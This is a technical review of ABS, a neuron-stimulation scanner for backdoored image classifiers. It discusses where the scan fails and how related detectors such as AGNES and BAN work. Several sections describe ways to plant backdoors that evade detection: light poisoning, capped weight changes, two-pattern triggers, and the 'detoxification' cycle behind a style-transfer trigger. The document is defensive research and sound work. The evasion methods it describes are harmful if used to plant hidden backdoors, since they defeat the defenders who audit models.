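The same calculation suggests that very narrow peaks were rare in the models that Liu and colleagues tested. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so 999 images count. Under the independence assumption, the scan would need to find a peak on 99.99% of images to have a 90% chance of finding it on all 999. All nine of their backdoored ImageNet models had a REASR of at least 90%.

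Attackers also have a reason to avoid narrow peaks, because a trigger will not push α to exactly the same value on every picture. If "car" wins only when α is between 69 and 71, a trigger that produces 68 on some pictures and 72 on others will often fail. A reliable backdoor therefore needs either a wide peak or an unusually steady trigger. But Liu and colleagues report no comparison between sampled and exact curves, so we don't know what share of peaks ABS misses.

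The scan can also miss wide peaks if they are far from the starting point. A long straight stretch looks like the end of the curve. Suppose the slope stays constant up to an activation of 50, and ABS then takes steps of 20, 40 and 80. It samples at 70, 110 and 190, so it misses a peak between 120 and 180, even though that peak is 60 units wide. Compromised neurons can work far from their ordinary values. In the CIFAR-10 models with the NiN design, reconstructed triggers increased their activation by about 102 times its original value on average, and in the ImageNet models by about 246 times. These ratios show how far the search may have to go, although they can be large simply because the original value is small.

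Some curves keep rising in a straight line after their last turning point, so their measured elevation depends on where ABS stops sampling. If the curves for the two strongest labels rise by 0.5 and 0.3 per unit after that point, every further 100 units add 20 to the neuron's ranking score. A benign neuron could in principle outrank a compromised one only because ABS sampled its curve further.

### Which neurons get a chance

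In the 2019 paper, ABS stimulates every inner neuron, but Liu warns that the released CIFAR-10 program may not support some network structures. The program expects a separate activation layer after each convolutional or fully connected layer, so a user whose model combines the activation with the layer before it has to rewrite the model first.

The scan's results also depend on what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. The ABS paper's derivation treats each position in the grid as a separate neuron. But Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, report that the ABS source code sets the whole map to one value. This saves a lot of time, but it puts the network in a state that they think no picture could produce. A small trigger in one corner raises the activations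 at only a few positions in the map, so the curve that ABS measures may peak at a different value from the one the trigger needs, or have no peak.

ABS ranks neurons from all layers and for all labels in a single list and keeps only the top ten, out of what can be millions in a large model. If the highest-ranked compromised neuron is eleventh, ABS builds no trigger from it, and the user cannot tell. On average, eight of the ten candidates were compromised in the face-recognition models but only two in the ImageNet models, which leaves less room for error. When Liu and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade ABS, they extended the list to 40.

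### What a wider search would cost

The run times show which of these limits a defender could relax without making the scan too slow. Liu and colleagues measured the run times on a server with eight graphics cards, using one image per label.

| Dataset and network | Images | Stimulation (seconds) | Building triggers (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 10 | 35 | 80 | 115 |
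| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 |
| Traffic signs, NiN | 43 | 144 | 90 | 234 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 43 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 1,000 | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 2,622 | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 |

Scanning the face-recognition model took about five hours, 98% of it spent on stimulation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons. The number of images probably matters too, because the ImageNet model, which has almost the same design, took only a quarter as long to stimulate. Likewise, stimulating NiN took about four times as long with 43 images as with ten.

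Finer sampling therefore takes a lot of computation for large models. Halving the distance between samples would roughly double the stimulation time, to about ten hours for the face-recognition model. Stimulating groups of neurons instead of single ones would increase the computation much more.

Testing more candidates takes little extra time by comparison. If each trigger-building time covers ten candidates, one candidate takes about 30 seconds in the face-recognition model. Testing 100 candidates instead of ten would then add 45 minutes to a five-hour scan. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a candidate takes about 100 seconds, so 100 would take almost three hours, compared with 21 minutes for the whole scan as published. Testing only the top ten candidates makes most sense for small but deep networks, and least for very large models, where ten candidates are the smallest fraction of all neurons.

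### The limit on trigger size

Liu and colleagues list being "trigger size agnostic" as an advantage of ABS. To test this, they backdoored CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering 2% to 25% of the image, a range taken from the TrojAI programme. They then scanned the models with different limits on the size of the reconstructed trigger. The table shows the resulting REASR.

| Size of the real trigger | 2% limit | 4% limit | 6% limit | 10% limit | 14% limit | 19% limit | 25% limit |
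|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 8% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 23% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 19% | 15% | 25% | 58% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 98% | 100% |

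Liu and colleagues limited the reverse-engineered trigger to 6% of the picture in all their other experiments. With that limit, the attack success rate of reverse-engineered triggers (REASR) is 100% when the real trigger covers up to 10% of the picture, but only 33%, 58% and 40% when it covers 14%, 19% and 25%, respectively. On a CIFAR-10 picture, 6% is about 61 pixels and 14% is about 143.

The claim holds only if the limit is at least as large as the trigger, and then every score is 85% or higher. ABS still improves on Neural Cleanse, which found none of the triggers larger than 6% of the picture in Liu and colleagues' tests. But a defender doesn't know the trigger's size, so ABS's performance at its usual setting does depend on it. The main detection results don't show this because most of the patches there covered about 6% of the picture, the same as the limit.

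The scores in the table appear to be averages. Each is a rounded multiple of 2.5%, which is what averaging four models tested on ten images each would give. A score of 58% could mean that all four models were borderline, or that two had a REASR of 100% and the others had 20% and 10%. The table shows that detection gets worse, but not how many backdoored models a fixed threshold would miss.

A defender could set the limit to 25%, which gave a perfect score for every trigger in this test. But a larger patch also gives the search more room to draw an ordinary feature of a label, such as a deer's antlers, which can raise the REASR of a clean model. Liu and colleagues tested the different limits only on backdoored models, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

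Detection depends on more than the area a trigger covers. Some of the triggers in the main experiments were faint changes spread over the whole picture, and ABS still reached a REASR of at least 90% for them with the 6% limit. The scan only needs a pattern that has the same effect on the neuron as the real trigger, and a small, strong patch can replace a large, faint one. This may also explain why a 6% patch is enough for a 10% trigger. For larger trigger patches, the network may have learned to respond only when more of the trigger is present than the limit allows.

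### Stimulating one neuron for a whole group

Liu and colleagues suggested that ABS would be faster if it could quickly skip uninteresting neurons. Dhonthi and colleagues tried this with their tool AGNES, which runs the classifier on benign images, groups neurons in the same layer that have similar activations, and stimulates only the neuron closest to the centre of each group. The researchers expect neurons that respond to the trigger to be almost inactive on benign images and so to fall in the same group. But that group may also contain benign neurons that happen to be inactive, and AGNES may stimulate one of them instead.

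For convolutional networks, AGNES stimulates 10% of the neurons and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It also changes single positions in a feature map instead of the whole map. For fully connected networks, it first merges each group of neurons into one representative neuron, which takes over the group's connections.

Dhonthi and colleagues compared AGNES with ABS on seven backdoored networks for German traffic signs. They counted the neurons from which each method could build a trigger that worked on at least 80% of the classes. For a solid red patch, AGNES found more of these neurons on five networks and the same number on two. The largest differences were ten for AGNES against seven for ABS, and five against two. They then tried five other triggers, all partly transparent. Across the 35 combinations of trigger and network, AGNES found more neurons in 20, the same number in ten,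 and fewer in five.

For a user, it matters more whether a scan finds any such neuron, because one is enough to reveal the backdoor. By my count of the published figures, plain ABS found none in seven of the 35 combinations, and AGNES found none in two.

AGNES took longer overall than ABS on convolutional networks. Its stimulation step was slightly faster, but grouping the neurons added much more time than this saved. For one small network, ABS needed 174 seconds for stimulation, while AGNES needed 156 seconds plus 1,684 seconds for grouping. Dhonthi and colleagues used 5,000 images for the grouping, so AGNES also lacks ABS's advantage of needing very few images.

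Eiermann's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction* (2024), reports similar results for traffic-sign models with six triggers. Grouping increased REASR by up to 33% and the number of detected compromised neurons by up to 59%, and detection was never worse than with plain ABS. Stimulation time fell for only one model.

These gains suggest that plain ABS misses some compromised neurons even after stimulating them. In the convolutional networks, AGNES stimulates only a subset of the neurons, so its gains must come from a later step or from how it changes the activations, not from covering more neurons. Setting a whole feature map to one value is a plausible cause of the misses. The fully connected networks have no feature maps, so the gains there need another explanation. Stimulating a representative neuron has the effect of stimulating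 its whole group, which could help if several neurons share the backdoor.

This evidence is limited. Eiermann is also a co-author of *AGNES*, and both works use the same traffic-sign dataset, so the thesis is not an independent confirmation. Its figures of 33% and 59% are the best results from a few models. Dhonthi and colleagues report no scans of clean models, so the additional detections might come with additional false alarms. Their results also vary a lot with the settings: on one network, AGNES found four neurons when it stimulated 30% of the network's neurons and none when it stimulated 40%. Their version of ABS found as many as 14 neurons in one model, so it cannot have used the top-10 cut of the 2019 paper.

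### Networks without turn points

The derivation of the NSF depends on ReLU, which some networks don't use. In a spiking neural network, each neuron adds up its input over time and outputs 1 (a spike) when the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A small change in one neuron can therefore make a later neuron jump from 0 to 1. This means the NSF need not be continuous, so samples that lie on a line are weak evidence of the values between them.

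*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested an adapted ABS on spiking networks that classify recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The scan flagged clean models as compromised. It also flagged the backdoored models, but named the wrong target label on every dataset. The paper suggests the lack of ReLU turn points as one possible explanation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat this explanation more firmly in the review of earlier work in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, writing that the missing turn points cause many false positives. But in their own experiment, their version of ABS produced no false positives, because it declared all 120 models clean, including the 90 that had a backdoor. When they skipped the reconstruction and used only the step that looks for suspicious neurons, it flagged four out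 of ten clean models on two of the three datasets and none on the third, and it seldom identified the right target label.

The two experiments used quite different versions of ABS. Li and colleagues generated inputs that maximised the firing rate of neurons in the last layer, instead of setting activations directly. They suspect that the reconstruction failed because event-camera recordings have a time dimension, which allows far more possible triggers. Both experiments are good evidence that ABS can't simply be moved to spiking networks, but neither shows that the missing turn points are the cause. Testing that would require replacing ReLU with a smooth function in an ordinary image classifier and keeping everything else the same. The result would also matter for many newer image classifiers, which use smooth activation functions. Their curves have no turn points but are still continuous,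 so sampling might work on them even though the test for straight lines no longer has an exact basis.

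## What happens when no single neuron carries the backdoor?

ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, so it can find a backdoor only if one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. If several neurons have to act together, finer sampling and a longer candidate list do not help. In 2019, Liu and colleagues reported that one neuron was enough in every backdoored model they studied, but in 2022, Qiu and colleagues concluded that this is rarely true in practice.

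### Two neurons that only work together

In the toy network, the trigger raised α from 20 to 70 and left β at 0. Suppose that the trigger now raises both to 70, and that the network answers "car" only when both are high. A few ReLU neurons can do this. In the next layer, one neuron passes α on unchanged, and another, δ, computes how far α exceeds β:

δ = max(0, α − β)

One layer further on, a neuron λ receives both:

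λ = max(0, α − δ − 50)

The difference α − δ always equals the smaller of α and β, so λ stays at 0 until both are above 50. If the score for "car" is 0.1 + 0.055 × λ, the network behaves like this:

| State | α | β | Smaller of the two | λ | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scan varies α | any value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scan varies β | 20 | any value | at most 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
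| Picture with the trigger | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 1.2 |

The curves for α and β are both flat, so both neurons have an elevation of 0, although the trigger works perfectly.

The scan may still find the backdoor, because λ is a neuron too. When ABS reaches λ's layer and raises λ alone, the score for "car" goes up. A network that needs α and β together has to combine them somewhere, and if a single neuron does this, it is the kind of compromised neuron that ABS looks for. To escape the scan completely, a backdoor has to depend on several neurons in every layer that the scan covers. Qiu and colleagues describe ABS as stimulating only selected layers, because testing all of them could take a lot of computation.

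Cooperation between neurons can also defeat the scan when it tries to build a trigger. Suppose λ is max(0, α + β − 100) and the trigger raises α + β to 140. The scan can reach the same sum by setting α to 140, so α looks suspicious. But ABS must then build a pattern that drives α to 140 by itself, and no such pattern may exist. A pattern that raised both activations would set off the backdoor, but the cost function penalises changes in the rest of the layer.

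Whether ABS finds such a pattern depends on the weights in the cost function. Liu and colleagues varied the weight on the candidate's activation by a factor of 10,000, and the average REASR on their backdoored NiN models stayed at 98%. But ABS had already found neurons in those models that worked alone, so the result is weak evidence about neurons that have to work together.

### Several compromised neurons are not a group

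Liu and colleagues can support the assumption that one neuron is enough to carry a backdoor. They report averages of 2 to 8 compromised neurons per model, each sufficient alone. Having several such neurons makes a backdoor easier to find, because they are alternatives to each other rather than a group whose members all have to be active.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. ABS first ranked all neurons by their individual effects, and Liu and colleagues then counted how many of the top ten had a REASR within five percentage points of the best. The best candidate always meets this criterion, so even a clean model would have a count of at least one. The stronger evidence is the high REASR scores, which mean that a pattern built from a single neuron worked on almost all the test images.

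Later papers sometimes don't distinguish between neurons that can each activate the backdoor alone and neurons that can do so only as a group. *FaceHack* (2020), which used facial characteristics as triggers, describes ABS as possibly unable to detect models with more than one compromised neuron. It found that several neurons in the second-to-last layer were strongly active in all eight of its backdoored models. But a strongly active neuron may be sufficient to activate the backdoor alone, necessary only as part of a group, or not necessary at all. Distinguishing these cases would require activating the neurons separately and then together.

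A trigger can be spread over the picture without the backdoor being spread over neurons, because a single neuron in a later layer can respond to pixels from all over the picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* argues that a spread trigger easily bypasses ABS because the method needs one neuron to activate the target label. Yet one of the triggers Liu and colleagues tested consisted of several separate pieces, and its REASR was 100% on all eight combinations of dataset and network.

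### Models with fewer poisoned images

Qiu and colleagues tested whether ABS depends on the poisoning rate. They trained two common designs, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner for CIFAR-10 and a white triangle in the bottom left corner for the traffic signs. Both triggers covered 3.5% of the picture and made the model assign every image the first label, so ABS was meant to detect this type of attack. For each combination of design and dataset, they compared poisoning rates of 50%, 11%, 1.5% and 0% (a clean model).

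All the backdoors had an ASR above 99%. ABS detected them at a poisoning rate of 50% but missed them at 11% and 1.5%, where REASR was below the 88% threshold and about as high as in the clean models. A threshold low enough to catch these backdoors would have flagged the clean models as well.

On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 11% means about 5,500 altered pictures. Qiu and colleagues point out that attackers usually poison only a few percent of the data, or even less than 1%. If their result holds generally, ABS works mainly on backdoors that use far more poisoned data than an attacker needs.

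They suggest that heavy poisoning changes neurons so much that one or a few come to express the backdoor, while lighter poisoning spreads it across the network. This is a plausible guess, but they don't report measuring which neurons the trigger activated. A low REASR can also mean that the scan missed a compromised neuron, for example because the neuron ranked eleventh or because the code stimulated a whole feature map at once. This is a real possibility, since AGNES found usable neurons in at least five cases where plain ABS found none.

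The researchers had the real triggers, so they could have tested their explanation by running the same picture with and without the trigger, copying one neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and checking whether the label changed. If no single neuron changed the label but a group did, the backdoor would be spread across several neurons. If one neuron was enough, the scan would be at fault for missing it.

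### Backdoors that barely change the weights

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a backdoor into a clean model while keeping every weight close to its original value. They expected this limit to force many neurons to share the backdoor. They poisoned half the training images, the rate at which ABS had worked before, so that light poisoning could not explain a failure. The table shows the highest REASR that ABS found in each model.

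| Network and dataset | Highest REASR, backdoored model | Highest REASR, clean model | ASR | Accuracy of the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 21.76% | 21.24% | 99.84% | 93.01% |
| ResNet18 on traffic signs | 9.58% | 8.56% | 99.78% | 97.85% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 56.03% | 57.67% | 99.82% | 92.32% |
| VGG16 on traffic signs | 31.16% | 32.68% | 99.91% | 97.55% |

The scores within each pair differ by less than two percentage points, and in both VGG16 pairs the clean model scored higher. ABS provided no usable information about these backdoors, even with the clean model for comparison.

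This is better evidence against ABS than the first experiment, because the triggers, designs, datasets and poisoning rate were the same as in the models that ABS had detected, and only the training method changed. But it doesn't prove that many neurons shared the backdoor. A neuron in the later layers of these networks adds up thousands of inputs, so many tiny changes to its weights can produce a large change in its activation. A single neuron may therefore still have a large effect even when each of its weights is limited.

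Qiu and colleagues present both experiments as ordinary cases, not as attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. That is fair for the poisoning rates, which any attacker might choose, but an attacker would have less reason to limit the weight changes, except to make the backdoor harder to find.

### Why the two papers disagree

The 2019 results look incompatible with these. Liu and colleagues tested five patch triggers and two filters at poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, on four network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for traffic signs. Of these models, 98 had a rate of 1% or 9%. They report a REASR of 90% to 100% for every combination of trigger, dataset and network. The lightly poisoned backdoors also worked, since the ASR of the patch triggers, averaged over the three rates, was at least 99.5%.

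Qiu and colleagues point to how the 2019 paper combined its scores. It gives a single REASR for the three poisoning rates without explaining whether this is an average, the best score or something else. If it is the best score, the models poisoned at 50% could account for all the good results. The paper's other figures do not settle this. In a later comparison, Liu and colleagues give an average of 95% for the seven pixel-space triggers on ImageNet, although they had earlier reported 100% for each of the seven.

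But they also plotted the scores of all their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models separately, and report that the backdoored and clean models can be effectively partitioned. If all the models poisoned at 1% and 9% had scored like clean ones, 98 of the 161 backdoored models in the plot would have been in the wrong group. So the way the scores were combined probably doesn't explain the conflict.

The networks may matter more, since the two papers used different versions of VGG and ResNet. Liu and colleagues scanned ResNet32, which has about 470,000 weights, while the 2022 experiments used ResNet18, which usually has about 11 million. In a wider network, training can spread a feature over more neurons, and a list of ten candidates covers a smaller fraction of them. ResNet18 had much lower REASR scores than VGG16 in the 2022 experiments. However, ABS did well on the 2019 paper's VGG network, which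 had 39 million weights, so size alone does not explain the results.

The triggers also differed. Most patches in the 2019 paper were red or yellow and covered about 6% of the picture, while those of 2022 were white and covered 3.5%. The size test in the 2019 paper suggests that the smaller size should have made detection easier. But white areas are common in ordinary pictures, so a white trigger might share neurons with benign features. One result is evidence against this explanation. ABS scored 100% on the backdoored traffic-sign model from *Neural Cleanse*, which had a white square as its trigger and 10% to 20% of its training data poisoned. However, that model was small, with about 570,000 weights.

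The two papers may also have used different code. Qiu and colleagues started from Liu's released code, whose Keras version works only on CIFAR-10, so they must have adapted it at least for the traffic signs. An error in the adaptation could lower REASR, but it would have to do so without affecting models poisoned at 50%, since ABS still detected those.

Training settings are another candidate. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) studied fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons which stay inactive on clean pictures. It worked on a published face-recognition backdoor but failed when they trained the same backdoor with different settings, because clean pictures then activated the backdoor's neurons too. The learning rate and similar settings can evidently change how a network stores a backdoor. Neither ABS paper varied these settings systematically.

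The network design, trigger colour, adapted code and training settings therefore all remain untested as explanations. Running the adapted program on the 21 backdoored CIFAR-10 models in Liu's repository would narrow them down. If it reproduces the 2019 scores, the difference comes from the models.

The 2019 paper covers far more models, but its authors were testing their own method. Qiu and colleagues had no stake in ABS, but they tested only two network designs and one trigger per dataset. Their results show that ABS can miss an ordinary backdoor with an attack success rate close to 100%. They don't establish how often this happens, and the evidence isn't enough to support the claim that the assumption rarely holds.

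### A backdoor that needs two patterns

Another way to make a backdoor depend on several neurons together is to require two patterns at once. Veldanda and Garg trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify pictures containing both a yellow triangle and a red square as horses. Neither pattern triggers the backdoor alone. The attack success rate was 99.9%, and ABS did not detect the backdoor.

The researchers attribute the miss to the scan's assumption that one neuron carries the backdoor. If two features have to be present, they argue, several neurons must be active. This resembles the toy network, where α responds to the triangle and β to the square. The same objection applies, because a later neuron that combines the two features would be a single compromised neuron. *FaceHack* reports that the researchers confirmed two neurons were responsible for a backdoor of this type, but two responsible neurons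 in one layer don't rule out a single one in a later layer.

The result comes from one model, for which Veldanda and Garg published no REASR. They had ABS only as an executable file for CIFAR-10 and one network design, so they could not test it on anything else. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same attack and the same failure to detect it, so the two papers should count as one observation. Neither paper reports a scan of the same network with a one-pattern backdoor, which would have shown whether ABS worked there at all. ABS could also have missed the backdoor because of its limit on trigger size, if the two patterns together covered more than 6% of the picture.

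Liu and colleagues had excluded attacks that require combinations of triggers from the scope of ABS, so, unlike the failures on ordinary white squares and triangles, the miss doesn't contradict their claims. But a defender cannot know in advance whether an attacker used one pattern or two.

### Why searching for groups is expensive

The obvious remedy is to stimulate several neurons together. Liu and colleagues write that this would require little change to the program, and they point to an experiment on 15 NiN models with patch triggers. They built triggers from several neurons by changing the cost function to reward the summed activation of all the compromised neurons that ABS had found. These triggers looked no better than those built from one neuron, and both kinds had a very high REASR.

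Every neuron in this experiment had already passed the single-neuron scan, so the experiment tested whether using more neurons improves a trigger but didn't test whether it reveals a hidden backdoor. Maximizing the sum of the activations may also be the wrong goal when neurons have to be active together. In the first toy example, a pattern that raises α to 140 and leaves β at 0 has the same sum as the real trigger, but the score for "car" stays at 0.1.

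The harder problem is finding the right group. Li and colleagues, in their survey of backdoors, already list the neuron-by-neuron search as a limitation of ABS. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the cost of that search is proportional to the number of neurons. The number of pairs grows much faster:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

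A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. A scan that tries 20 values for each neuron would need to try 400 combinations for each pair. Scanning all pairs would then take about 100,000 times as long as scanning all single neurons. If the single-neuron scan took 35 seconds, as it did for NiN on CIFAR-10, scanning all pairs would take about 40 days.

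Restricting the search to pairs within the same layer shortens the scan. If the 10,000 neurons were divided equally among ten layers, about 5 million pairs would remain, and the scan would take about four days. But a large model has millions of neurons, and a backdoor may be spread across more than two of them.

A practical scan therefore needs a way to guess which neurons belong together, a problem Liu and colleagues left to later work. AGNES partly addresses it by merging similar neurons. It would find the backdoor in the toy network if it put α and β in the same group, but it might not group them, because their activations on an ordinary picture are 20 and 0.

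### Disturbing all the neurons at once

Other methods do not search for particular neurons. Veldanda and colleagues retrain the suspect network on clean pictures with random noise added, using a high learning rate so that it forgets what the clean pictures do not reinforce. On the two-pattern model, this reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 4.4%. A second stage, which learns from suspicious pictures that arrive after deployment, reduced it to 2.3%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 87.7% to 84.1%. The method repairs a model without determining whether it had a backdoor, so the owner of a clean model would lose accuracy without any benefit.

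*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that disturbs all neurons together. It multiplies each neuron's weights and constant by factors close to 1, with changes of up to 30% on CIFAR-10, and uses gradients to choose the factors that cause the most errors on clean pictures. The errors should be spread over many labels in a clean model but concentrate on the target label in a backdoored one, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to that label.

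The noise alone gave results that varied a lot from one search to the next, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They look at the features that the network passes to its final layer and search for a mask that splits them into two sets. The search minimises this cost:

cost = error with the kept features − error with the remaining features + 0.75 × size of the mask

The kept features should be enough to classify pictures correctly, so the remaining set should contain most of the backdoor's features. BAN then runs the disturbed network with only the remaining features and counts how many pictures go to each label. In a test with a small fully connected network, a backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 pictures to the target label, compared with 419 for a clean model.

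Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 360 CIFAR-10 models with three network designs and five types of attack. It classified 97.22% of them correctly, compared with 60.56% for Neural Cleanse and 86.39% for the best competing method. It missed ten of the 300 backdoored models and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. It also detected all 80 backdoored models trained on traffic signs and made no errors on 60 models trained on two larger datasets.

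Part of this test resembles the 2022 test that ABS failed. Xu and colleagues included 40 ResNet18 and VGG16 models backdoored with a 3-by-3-pixel patch at a 5% poisoning rate, and BAN detected 39 of them. Qiu and colleagues had found that ABS missed every backdoor at two poisoning rates, one below 5% and one above. Light poisoning therefore leaves traces that a detector can find, even if a single-neuron scan does not. The comparison is indirect because Xu and colleagues did not run ABS and used different patches and training settings.

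BAN also needs more clean pictures than ABS: 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10, compared with ten for ABS. The user has to set the size of the noise, and Xu and colleagues chose smaller values for datasets with larger pictures.

A scan that disturbs every neuron can still leave some combinations untested. In the first toy example, an ordinary picture leaves λ far below its activation point. If β stays at 0, λ also stays at 0, even when every other neuron changes by 30% in the most favourable direction. The score for "car" doesn't change, so the search has no gradient to follow. BAN could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on such a strict combination. The two-pattern model would be a natural test, but the BAN experiments did not include it.

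## Which kinds of backdoor fall outside the scan's assumptions?

ABS looks for backdoors in which a single trigger sends pictures of every class to one target label, works almost every time, and is already active when the defender runs the scan. An attacker can build a backdoor that lacks one or more of these properties, or use a trigger that needs two patterns at once. Researchers have measured how ABS handles backdoors that work on a single class and triggers that transform the whole picture. For the other kinds below, the argument against ABS is based on its design rather than on measurements.

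### Backdoors that work on only one class

A source-specific backdoor changes the model's prediction only on pictures of one class, such as stop signs. This should weaken two steps of the scan. The ranking step keeps a neuron's smallest elevation over all the images, so a neuron that raises "speed limit" only on stop signs gets a minimum near zero. In the final test, a defender with one picture per CIFAR-10 label has nine pictures from outside the target class, and even a perfect copy of the trigger would work on only one of them, for a REASR of about 11%.

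Liu and colleagues excluded attacks whose triggers each work on only one class from the scope of ABS, but they ran one test. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures to give a CIFAR-10 ResNet ten triggers, each of which made it label one class as the next in the list (planes as cars, cars as birds, and so on). The triggers worked on 93.7% of pictures on average, and the model's accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Because each trigger worked on just one class, they gave the scan five additional images per label for the final test.

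| Target label | REASR, backdoored model | REASR, clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 100% | 17% |
| Car | 100% | 33% |
| Bird | 100% | 33% |
| Cat | 100% | 17% |
| Deer | 100% | 100% |
| Dog | 100% | 50% |
| Frog | 100% | 17% |
| Horse | 100% | 0% |
| Ship | 17% | 0% |
| Truck | 100% | 17% |

ABS reportedly found nine of the ten triggers and missed the one that made the model classify horses as ships. But the deer label also scored 100% without a backdoor, using a pattern that looked like antlers, so a perfect score for deer doesn't show that a model is backdoored. REASR separated the backdoored model from the clean ones on eight labels.

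These scores are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from six pictures of a single class. The missed trigger worked on one picture out of six, too few for an unlucky sample to explain. The perfect scores are less certain, because a pattern that works on only 61% of a class's pictures would succeed on all six one time in twenty.

The ranking step did better than the minimum rule implies. Liu and colleagues describe no change to that rule and write that the triggers had no effect on pictures from other classes. The ranking step probably did better because elevation measures how much a label's score rises, not whether the model's answer changes. A neuron can raise the score for "bird" on a picture of a ship without raising it above the score for "ship". An attacker could try to prevent this rise by also training on stamped pictures of the other classes with their correct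 labels. The ten-trigger test doesn't show whether ABS would find such a backdoor.

Using extra images also removes one of the scan's main advantages, which is that it needs very few. At six images per label, the defender needs 60 for CIFAR-10, 258 for the German traffic sign dataset and 6,000 for ImageNet.

### Several targets or several triggers

The ranking rule lowers the score of any neuron that raises two labels. Suppose an attacker has two triggers, one for "car" and one for "bird", and the network uses the same neuron to recognise both. To use invented numbers, say this neuron raises "car" by at least 12 on every picture and "bird" by at least 11.5. Its ranking score is the difference between the two, which is only 0.5. If ten benign neurons score higher, ABS never builds a trigger from the shared neuron, even if those ten have weak effects.

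A neuron can get a low ranking score even when the two labels rise at different activations, because ABS takes the peak of each label's curve separately. If "car" rises by 12 at an activation of 70 and "bird" rises by 12 at 120, the score is 0, although only one label is high at a time. A rule that compared the labels at the same activation would keep this neuron.

A trigger's target can also depend on the picture's original class, so that the same sticker turns planes into cars and cars into birds. A neuron behind this backdoor might raise "car" only on the picture of a plane and "bird" only on the picture of a car. The minimum for every label would then be about zero, and so would the ranking score.

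These failures are inferred from the published algorithm rather than measured, and they all require the targets to share a neuron. If each trigger has its own neuron, each of those neurons raises one label and can rank highly, so having several targets is not enough to hide a backdoor from ABS. The source-specific test supports this, since that model had ten target labels and the scan still built working triggers for nine of them.

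Several triggers aimed at the same label should be even less of a problem for the ranking rule, because each trigger's neuron raises that label and the scan needs to find only one of these neurons. The weak point would be the training argument behind ABS, which relies on a uniform trigger, because an attacker who divides the poisoned pictures among many triggers gives the network fewer examples of each. Liu and colleagues left attacks with multiple triggers to future work.

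### Filters and learned transformations

ABS can find some triggers that change the whole image. It reached a REASR of at least 90% for the Nashville and Gotham filters, which a single layer of transformation can imitate. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a patch, identified the target label in only 17% to 33% of the models with filter triggers, even when it had the full training set.

ABS's search for a transformation depends on the weight of the similarity term in its cost function, which Liu and colleagues set to 10 by default. On the backdoored NiN models, the average REASR was 98% for weights from 0.1 to 10, but fell to 25% at 100 and 10% at 1,000. A filter changes the whole picture, so weighting similarity too heavily rules out the transformation that the scan is looking for. The default is at the upper end of the range that worked, and a filter that alters pictures more heavily might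 need a lower weight.

Liu and colleagues warned that more complex transformations could make ABS ineffective. A year later, Cheng, Liu and colleagues built such an attack in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020). Their trigger is a CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to give pictures from one collection the style of another. They trained it on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the pictures for each label to make any picture look as if it were taken at sunset. The attacker keeps this network secret and runs a picture through it to set off the backdoor.

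Cheng and colleagues show an example in which a classifier trained on data poisoned with sunset pictures learned only that the poisoned pictures were purplish. An ordinary colour filter that made pictures purplish also set off the backdoor. Training stops at a feature that is enough to separate the poisoned pictures from the others. If the network has learned a simpler transformation than the attacker's, a scan doesn't have to reproduce the original, so ABS may still be able to find a backdoor planted with a complicated trigger.

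To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues repeat a cycle that they call detoxification:

1. They compare the activations of inner neurons on ordinary pictures and on their sunset versions, and mark the neurons that differ most as compromised.
2. They train a second generative network to produce pictures that strongly activate those neurons. These pictures contain the simple feature, such as the purple tint.
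3. They add the pictures to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the classifier, which teaches it to ignore the simple feature.
4. They poison the classifier again with sunset pictures and return to the first step, until the second network finds nothing more or the computing budget runs out.

The backdoor then moves to later layers and involves more neurons, whose activations each differ less between ordinary and stamped pictures. This weakens the signal in the ranking step. It also makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, because the easy patterns no longer work.

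Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on nine image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, and report that ABS could not detect their backdoored models. Neural Cleanse and a third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns, also failed. Three of the four researchers had also developed ABS, so they probably ran it correctly. Their attack combines a complex trigger with training that removes simple features, and the purple example suggests that the training matters at least as much as the trigger.

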